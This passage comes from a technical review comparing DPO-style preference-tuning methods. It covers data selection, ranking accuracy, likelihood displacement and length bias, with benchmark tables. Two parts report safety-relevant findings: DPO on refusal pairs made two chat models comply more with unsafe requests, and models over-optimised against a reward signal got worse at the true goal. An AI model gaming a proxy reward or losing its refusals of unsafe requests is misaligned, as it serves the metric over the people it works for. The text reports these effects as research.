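If several changes to DPO each help for a different reason, combining them might help more. *RainbowPO*, from Columbia University and Capital One, breaks about ten methods into seven components and tests the components singly and in combination. Following the SimPO study, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on pairs of its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model ArmoRM had picked the pairs. Both GPT-4 Turbo and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

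Most components had little effect when added to DPO one at a time. The table gives the average change in win rate across both judges, with and without the length adjustment.

| Component added to DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Dividing by answer length | +1.8 |
| Weighting pairs by predictability | +0.2 |
| Choosing pairs by rejection sampling | +0.1 |
| Mixing LN-DPO's and SimPO's margins | 0.0 |
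| Fixed margin, as in SimPO | −0.7 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.2 |

Dividing by length, which turns DPO into LN-DPO, was the only component that noticeably helped on its own. The mixed margin, a weighted average of SimPO's fixed margin and the one LN-DPO takes from the reference model, helped only after this change, adding 1.6 points. Adding an SFT term to LN-DPO lowered the win rate by 2.3 points.

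The final method combines length normalisation, the mixed margin and the weighting by predictability, which gives more weight to pairs whose tokens the reference model can easily predict. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it scored 51.7%, against 41.9% for the DPO baseline. About one point of that gain came from a change to the learning rate's warm-up, not to the loss. With the Llama judge, the combined method scored 63.9% and the baseline 57.8%.

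The two judges also disagreed about the method's components. Removing the mixed margin from the finished method lowered its score by 1.1 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but raised it by 0.7 when the Llama model was. The team tuned each new component in turn on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark also used for the final results, so the combined method had more chances than plain DPO to fit that benchmark.

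The study also shows how much SimPO's lead over DPO depends on the conditions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an adjustment for length, SimPO scored 48.0% and DPO 38.0% after one pass over the data. After three passes and further tuning, SimPO scored 48.4% and DPO 43.7%, about half the earlier gap. Without the length adjustment, the two were nearly level at 44.6% and 43.9%, and the Llama judge put DPO slightly ahead.

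In its original one-stage form, ORPO scored 22.9% after one pass, no better than the chat model before training. After Gorbatovski and colleagues rebuilt it as a two-stage method, it tied for first place in their comparison. A single rank for ORPO is therefore not very informative.

Under careful testing, the differences between losses are fairly narrow. In models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained on fixed pairs after adequate SFT, pairwise losses beat the pointwise ones tested, though the evidence at 7 billion does not extend to mathematics. Length normalisation also improves scores on AlpacaEval 2, particularly the length-adjusted ones. This gain may not carry over to other data and judges, since the best runs of length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) and DPO were practically tied in the robustness study by Ahrabian and colleagues. No well-tuned pairwise loss consistently wins across models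 and benchmarks.

### The loss against the data

Changing the training pairs can make more difference than changing the loss. Ivison and colleagues found this when they compared PPO and DPO on several datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* provides a cleaner test because it uses DPO throughout and varies only the dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks after SFT. Training it with DPO on five datasets gave averages from 50.2 to 54.0, and the preference data for Tülu 3 gave the highest. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the averages ranged from 57.0 to 59.6. By comparison, the best SimPO and DPO runs in a similar test in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* were only about one point apart.

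These benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following, but not which answers people prefer. The datasets also differ in size and subject, and some of the gains come from training on the skill being tested. When the Llama model was trained only on programming pairs, its score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1.

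The study also used a separate reward model to check the order of the answers in each pair. In four of the five datasets, that model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The team treats the remaining pairs as likely mistakes, though the reward model could be wrong about some of them. The team then selected pairs from all five datasets using both prompt quality and reward scores, as filtering by only one of these was not enough. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's data but produced better results on key benchmarks.

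Researchers disagree about what makes a preference pair useful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answer and much less on that of the rejected one. On this view, a larger contrast between the answers helps mostly because the chosen answer tends to be better. The delta learning experiments are hard to reconcile fully with this view, because an 8-billion-parameter model improved even though smaller models had written both answers. The quality of the chosen answer may matter most in ordinary datasets without being essential for every gain.

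A related question is whether to keep pairs that are hard for a model to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by training a model with DPO on half of a dataset, calculating its loss on the other half, and averaging the results over different splits. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across random samples of the data and across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so difficulty seems to be largely a property of the pair.

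They then trained four models on UltraFeedback with and without the harder half. All four did better without it, as judged by the reward model ArmoRM. Showing the easy pairs first made little further difference. DPO on the easier half had win rates 9–16% higher than standard DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and also outperformed SimPO.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are mostly not mislabelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. This rules out most of those labels being backwards, but they could still be close to random. Reversing random labels changes nothing on average, while removing those pairs removes noise. The paper also found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which suggests that at least some hard pairs contain something to learn.

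The comparison doesn't account for the extra computing behind the gain from filtering. Ranking the pairs required six extra training runs on half the data each, equivalent to three full runs, and a developer could use that computing to tune DPO instead. Gao and colleagues also used results on AlpacaEval 2's prompts to decide how much of UltraFeedback to discard, and took their scores for standard DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO from the SimPO study instead of training those models again.

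Discarding hard pairs may also waste good answers. In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the two scores differ by less than one point. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs are still informative and proposes using the SFT loss for them and DPO's loss for the easy ones. If two answers score 4.5 and 4.0, their order may be doubtful, but the chosen one is probably still worth imitating. In the *RainbowPO* experiments, adding an SFT term to every pair made the model worse, so any benefit from this approach would have to come from choosing the loss according to each pair's difficulty.

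## Does the trained model rank answers as people do?

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The result was surprising because DPO's loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. This test measures what models learned about pairs that people had already judged, whereas most of the comparisons described so far evaluated new answers that the models wrote.

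### Two kinds of accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Implicit reward accuracy is the share in which training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A model can score well on the second measure and badly on the first, because if it strongly favoured the rejected answer before training, the chosen answer can gain a lot and still be less probable.

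RewardBench, a public test of reward models, scores DPO models on the accuracy of their implicit reward. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because software samples answers from the trained model's probabilities, not from the ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's.

They measured it on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with verdicts from several people on each pair. They also used the formula for the best model under DPO and RLHF to calculate an ideal accuracy, the accuracy a perfectly trained model would reach. This ideal depends on β, so the table gives the median over five values of β from 0.01 to 10. The "per token" columns compare average token probabilities to correct for answer length.

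| Model | Per token, measured | Per token, ideal | Whole answer, measured | Whole answer, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 7B (DPO) | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The whole-answer figures are below 50% largely because people often chose the longer answer, and longer answers have lower probabilities. On HH-RLHF, Llama 2 Chat ranked 46.2% of test pairs correctly by this measure, and the much weaker GPT-2 ranked 46.0%. Preference training made little difference. With the correction for length, Zephyr's accuracy went from 49.5% after SFT to 50.9% after DPO, and Tülu 2's went from 51.8% to 51.4%.

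The ideal figures are probably too high. Chen and colleagues treated four agreeing raters as a 99.9% majority, but if 80% of people prefer an answer, four raters will all choose it about 41% of the time. The whole-answer ideals are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a 99.9% majority could reverse the reference model's ranking only if that model made the rejected answer less than about twice as likely as the preferred one. Tülu 2's reference model ranked 42% of pairs correctly, so reaching even its lowest reported ideal, 91%, would require nearly half of all pairs to be misranked by less than this factor of two. That is unlikely for answers of many tokens. The measured accuracies are unaffected, but the gap between them and the ideal may be smaller than it looks.

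### Why the loss can fall while the order stays wrong

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −20. The rejected answer starts out about 22,000 times as likely. After some training, the log-probabilities are −28 and −24. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 4, so the scaled margin is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.437. The implicit reward now favours the chosen answer, but the model is still 55 times as likely to write the rejected one.

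To reverse the order, training must close the whole gap of 10, which brings the loss down to $-\log\sigma(1)$, or about 0.313. In general, if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With a gap of 30, the loss would have to fall below 0.049 for the model to rank the pair correctly. The model can therefore have the same loss on two pairs but rank only one correctly, because the reference model's gap differs between them.

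Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF to check how often training corrects a wrong ranking. When the loss on unseen pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. DPO had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit. The hardest pairs to correct had much longer answers, while in the easier pairs the chosen answer was usually clearly better.

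### When even the ideal model has the order wrong

More training would not correct every pair. With the same reference model and a share $p$ of raters preferring the chosen answer, the ideal model's ratio between the two answers is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = e^{-10}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{10}$$

Here, the ideal model is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one only if $p/(1-p)$ is greater than $e$, so more than about 73% of raters must prefer the chosen answer. If 70% do, the model is still 4.6 times as likely to write the rejected one. The threshold is 52.5% at β = 0.01 and 99.3% at β = 0.5, because a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, which ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

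Yang and colleagues base their condition for the equivalence of DPO and RLHF on this threshold. Below it, they argue, RLHF converges to a model that still favours the rejected answer, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the chosen answer gains, however large the gain.

The two goals do diverge, but the reference model does not seem to be the cause. The proof of this divergence counts only verdicts in favour of the chosen answer. IPO was designed to address this problem of one-sided labels, which also affects pairs that the reference model ranks correctly.

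The analysis is more useful for estimating how often the shared ideal model ranks a pair in the wrong order. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues estimate that this happens in 45.5% of pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. In their data, the gap between the reference model's two log-probabilities has a standard deviation of about 47, but the rewards shift that gap by only 0.2 on average in the ideal model. That implies an average reward gap of 0.02, or a 50.5% preference for the chosen answer, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If 73% of people preferred the chosen answer in each pair, the shift would be 10. With a roughly bell-shaped spread, the ideal model would still have the order wrong in about 37% of pairs.

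A wide gap also makes a pair hard to correct in practice, because DPO gives each pair less weight as its margin grows. If the reference model's gap is 47, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the two answers are equally likely.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization. They abbreviate it to CPO, but it is a different method from Contrastive Preference Optimization, an older one with the same initials. It subtracts an extra margin inside DPO's logistic function:

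$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss then stays high until the chosen answer has gained more. With whole-answer probabilities, this margin would be over two trillion for the pair above at the recommended γ of 0.25, so the experiments presumably used averages over tokens.

In the main test, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the constrained method had a length-adjusted score of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. On Arena-Hard, the constrained method scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. The constrained method's lead over DPO grew when the team deliberately degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% of the data. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the constrained method then scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%.

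Another of their tests casts doubt on the idea that the reference model's wrong starting order is the main problem. They ran DPO with the reference model's gap set to zero wherever it favoured the rejected answer, which should have removed most of the problem if that idea were right. The resulting model scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the constrained method under the same judge, so much of the constrained method's benefit must come from something else in the added margin.

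### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also lower the probability of both answers. If the log-probabilities in the example had moved from −30 and −20 to −32 and −28, the scaled margin would again be 0.6 and the loss 0.437, but the chosen answer would be only 14% as likely as before. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls.

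The lost probability must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see where the probability goes, they trained models on a single prompt, in which the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

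This happens because of how a model computes probabilities. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and each token has its own list. The better a token's list matches the hidden embedding, the more probable the token is. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

A toy version with one number per word shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the number measures how negative a word is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, towards less negative words. Multiplying this by each word's number gives the change in its score: −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The score for "No" falls less than the score for "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises.

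For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

The score's first term is high when the two sums point the same way, and the second subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. The team sorted UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO separately on five groups of 512 pairs. Chosen answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

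### The refusal experiment

The most worrying result comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a small reward model to break ties.

After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The results on unseen prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the training pair were refusals, so the models were mostly being trained to prefer one refusal to another. Training instead moved probability away from both refusals and towards complying with the request. The starting models had generated the answers, so drawing training pairs from the model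 is not enough to prevent this shift.

The team then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose above its starting level instead of falling. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Most of the discarded pairs had two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer could avoid much of the harm by training only on pairs with one of each. This fits the earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that dropping pairs with two unsafe answers made a DPO model safer.

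Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable. It is more likely to do harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and points out that few answers to such problems are correct, so any probability a correct answer loses is likely to go to wrong ones.

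*ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that handle both images and text, but its DPO run doesn't fit the definition. The chosen answers' implicit reward rose, then fell to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. An implicit reward starts at zero, so at +2 the chosen answers were still more likely than before training.

### Repairs

Three proposed repairs change the loss so that lowering both answers no longer pays. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, compare them.

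DPO-Positive, or DPOP, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\hat r(y_c)\big)\Big)$$

A second approach adds an SFT term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$, to the ordinary DPO loss. Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability of the rejected answer with a mixture:

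$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

The mixture's probability for an answer cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference model's. With λ at 0.5, even reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero lowers the loss no more than halving it would in ordinary DPO. Any further improvement has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability.

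The table gives each loss for the example pair at β = 0.1. In both outcomes, the chosen answer has gained 6 relative to the rejected one.

| Loss | Start (−30, −20) | Chosen answer gains (−28, −24) | Both answers lose (−32, −28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.913 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 30.693 | 28.437 | 32.437 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.761 |

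DPO's loss is the same for both outcomes, while the other three losses rise above their starting values when both answers lose probability. But all four losses decrease in the middle column, where the rejected answer is still 55 times as likely as the chosen one, so preventing displacement does not by itself correct the ranking.

Each repair also has a weakness. DPOP's penalty stops once the chosen answer is back at its starting probability, so it does little to raise that probability further. The SFT term can overwhelm the comparison between chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training, DPO raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a weight of β × 0.5 = 0.05, while the SFT term's weight is 1 and never shrinks. In a deliberately long run on 1% of UltraFeedback, the SFT term pushed the chosen answers' probability towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference. Bounded-DPO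 guarantees that the chosen answer keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability, but only for a single pair whose loss falls at every step.

Cho and colleagues trained 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on UltraFeedback with Bounded-DPO and with DPO. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the smaller model scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO, and the larger model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with DPO. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the smaller model scored 30.0% with Bounded-DPO and 27.5% with DPO. The team ran each configuration once, so chance could account for gaps of this size, and neither benchmark measures which answers people prefer.

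*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) still uses the SFT term, adding it to length-normalised DPO. The study finds that the term largely keeps the chosen answers' probability from falling, but did not test whether the probability would have fallen without it.

A newer repair, in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026), starts from the KL penalty. The paper proves that DPO's loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the answers in the dataset. Each answer's penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, and this is lowest at $t = 1/e$ (about 0.37) rather than at $t = 1$. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it, the ideal model under this narrower penalty gives each answer in the dataset at most 37%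 of its probability under the reference model.

Their method, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$ instead, which is lowest when the probability has not changed. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes and report that SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO. They describe its performance only as competitive with DPO's, so reducing displacement did not bring a clear gain in quality.

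### Over-optimisation

Too much preference training can also make a model match preferences less well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human raters and trained a second on the first one's preference labels. When they optimised a language model too hard against the second, its score from the first began to fall. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the same would happen with DPO.

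In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. When β allowed large changes from the reference model, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO.

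The win rates fit a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The win rate rises with distance until $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, then falls as the logarithm outweighs the gain.

The accuracy of the implicit reward was almost no help in predicting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both.

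Chen and colleagues found a similar divergence between ranking accuracy and win rate. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on unseen pairs was still improving. When they changed the loss to give the reference model more influence, the two measures again moved together.

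They suspect that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability a model acquires in its initial training. Their evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, but Meng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they raised SimPO's margin.

### Users see answers, not rankings

A model with low ranking accuracy can still give good answers, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. After training, the model in the worked example would write the rejected answer about once in 26 billion attempts and the chosen one about once in 1.4 trillion. A user will see neither, so their order does not directly affect what the user reads.

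A model can have a ranking accuracy of zero and still nearly always give the kind of answer people prefer. Suppose people prefer thorough answers to a curt one. A model writes a thorough answer 99% of the time, choosing evenly among a billion wordings, and the same curt answer 1% of the time. The curt answer is then about ten million times as likely as any particular thorough one, so the model wrongly ranks the curt answer higher in every pair.

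Real models also improve without ranking pairs much better. DPO raised Zephyr's per-token accuracy on HH-RLHF by only 1.4 points. Meng and colleagues used a similar recipe and the same base model, and their DPO training nearly doubled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

A fall in the chosen answers' probability can also be harmless because developers often run SFT on those answers first, so the reference model already writes similar text. Averaged over such text, the change in log-probability is roughly the negative of the KL divergence between the reference and trained models, which is below zero whenever the model changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates initially improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and worsened only later. They conclude that some decline is necessary for improvement.

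This defence is weaker when other software uses a model's probabilities to score answers, because a wrong ranking then affects the result directly. It also does not apply to the refusal experiment, in which the answers that users would see became less safe.

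## Side effects: longer answers, less variety, unfamiliar subjects

Training on comparisons also changes features of a model's answers that raters weren't asked to judge, and the best documented of these is length. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. But when Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on these pairs with DPO, its answers were about twice as long as those in the dataset. The same happened with Reddit summaries, where the chosen ones average 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. Lower values of β produced longer answers.

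### How length enters the loss

DPO's implicit reward is β times a sum with one term per token, so longer answers have more terms. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both answers to a prompt, so the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. A chosen answer of 200 tokens gains 4, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens gains 2. With β at 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. If the shorter answer is chosen instead, the margin is −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.798.

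Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long chosen answers and underestimates that of short ones. The shorter answer would have the advantage if every token had lost 0.02, as can happen when DPO lowers the probability of both answers. Summing over tokens makes the loss sensitive to length, but it does not fully explain why answers get longer.

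An experiment in the same paper shows how strong this sensitivity can be. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model separately on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The SFT model averaged 49.7 over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. DPO on the pairs with longer chosen answers raised the average to 51.0. DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen answers lowered it to 40.6, and the score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 37.2 to 6.0. With a loss that removes the effect of length, training on the pairs with shorter chosen answers gave an average of 49.7 and an IFEval score of 33.9.

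Park and colleagues instead offer the explanation that DPO's implicit reward extrapolates badly. On answers from the dataset, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30–46% of its variance. Part of that correlation is probably automatic. The implicit reward is proportional to the log-ratio between the trained and reference models. The average of this log-ratio over the trained model's own answers is the KL divergence, and each further token adds zero or more to it on average. Longer answers would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the model had no preference for length.

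### R-DPO: a price per token

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, goes back to the RLHF objective and subtracts a penalty of α for every token. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, minus the usual KL penalty. The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

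With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90, so an answer needs a higher reward to justify its length. Solving this for the reward gives the same expression as in DPO's derivation plus $\alpha|y|$. Within a pair, $Z(x)$ cancels as before, but the difference in length remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r) + \alpha|y_c| - \alpha|y_r|\big)$$

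The term $\alpha|y_c|$ discourages longer answers, even though it has a plus sign. When the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the added term lowers the loss from the start, so the pair has less influence on training. With α at 0.01 and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's starting weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer therefore influence training most.

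To test R-DPO, the team had GPT-4, which itself tends to favour longer answers, compare each model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones. At the same β, the length penalty shortened answers considerably without significantly changing the win rate. The team also compared R-DPO models trained at a low β with plain DPO models trained at a β of 0.5, which wrote answers of the same average length. R-DPO's win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on Reddit summaries. But plain DPO wrote short answers at that β largely because it had changed little from the SFT model. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty lets a developer train harder without getting longer answers, rather than that the penalty itself adds 20%.

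On HH-RLHF, plain DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. With the length penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that plain DPO quickly exploits length and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

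### SamPO and LD-DPO

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, uses the same number of tokens from both answers. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, it draws 100 tokens at random from the chosen answer and sums the changes in log-probability for only those tokens. Averaging over tokens, as LN-DPO does, also removes the effect of length, but Lu and colleagues found that a rescaled average performed worse than sampling.

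Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep every token but discount the excess. Their method, LD-DPO, counts tokens in full up to the length $m$ of the shorter answer and multiplies the log-probabilities of the rest by a setting α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to R-DPO's penalty):

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le m} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t > m} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

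An α of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and an α of 0 leaves out the excess. The table shows the scaled margins for the earlier example, in which every token gained 0.02, assuming that LD-DPO treats the reference model the same way.

| Loss | Chosen answer has 200 tokens, rejected 100 | Chosen answer has 100 tokens, rejected 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| SamPO | 0 | 0 |
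| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

SamPO and LD-DPO remove some or all of the advantage of having more tokens. R-DPO instead offsets it by changing the weight of each pair.

Liu and colleagues' theoretical explanation for DPO's long answers is also unconvincing. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer, usually the longer one, and conclude that training favours raising the probability of long chosen answers. But training adjusts the model's weights, and a given adjustment changes a small probability by proportionally less. The two effects cancel, so DPO's gradient gives the log-probabilities of both answers the same factor.

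Their experiments are better evidence for the method. They trained six models on UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-adjusted win rates and average answer lengths for two of the models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B base, win rate | Tokens | Llama 3 8B instruct, win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or released model | 8.4% | 167 | 38.3% | 326 |
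| DPO | 12.6% | 235 | 40.2% | 393 |
| R-DPO | 12.2% | 155 | 41.1% | 318 |
| SimPO | 10.0% | 194 | 39.1% | 374 |
| SamPO | 14.6% | 200 | 40.8% | 368 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8% | 144 | 44.0% | 308 |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models, but it also had a tuning advantage, because the team tried ten values of α and reports only one setting for each rival. The best α for the Llama 3 chat model was 0.5, and completely ignoring the excess tokens gave worse results. The end of a long answer therefore seems to contain some of what makes people prefer it.

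DPO does not always make answers longer. When Lu and colleagues used it to train the same Llama 3 chat model, the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed, from 421 tokens to 422. Answers can also become too short. On HH-RLHF, their SimPO model averaged 15 tokens, with replies such as "Sure!" where the dataset's answer promised to send some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's replies to the SFT model's 79% of the time. The figure was 74% for DPO, whose replies averaged 250 tokens, and 83% for SamPO, whose replies averaged 113.

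### People rate SamPO

Lu and colleagues also had people judge the trained models, which few studies in this field have done. They trained an SFT version of Qwen1.5-72B with SamPO and with DPO, using about 480,000 preference pairs for SamPO. Thirty annotators with university degrees marked answers as acceptable or incorrect on 500 to 1,000 difficult prompts for each of three tasks. The table shows the scores in per cent.

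| | Reading comprehension | Logical reasoning | Role-play | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.25 | 69.52 | 59.12 | 69.96 |
| DPO | 85.33 | 73.25 | 57.41 | 72.00 |
| SamPO | 87.50 | 83.57 | 63.61 | 78.23 |

DPO raised the average by two points but lowered the role-play score by 1.7 points. That drop could be due to chance, since a score based on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. SamPO's ten-point lead over DPO in logical reasoning is too large to be due to chance.

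The result supports SamPO more clearly than it supports the theory about length. The paper does not report how long the answers in this test were, and it isn't obvious why less verbosity would fix so many reasoning errors. The annotators also did not choose between the models' answers, so a model could score well with acceptable answers that people would not necessarily prefer, such as correct but dull ones.

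### When length is what people want

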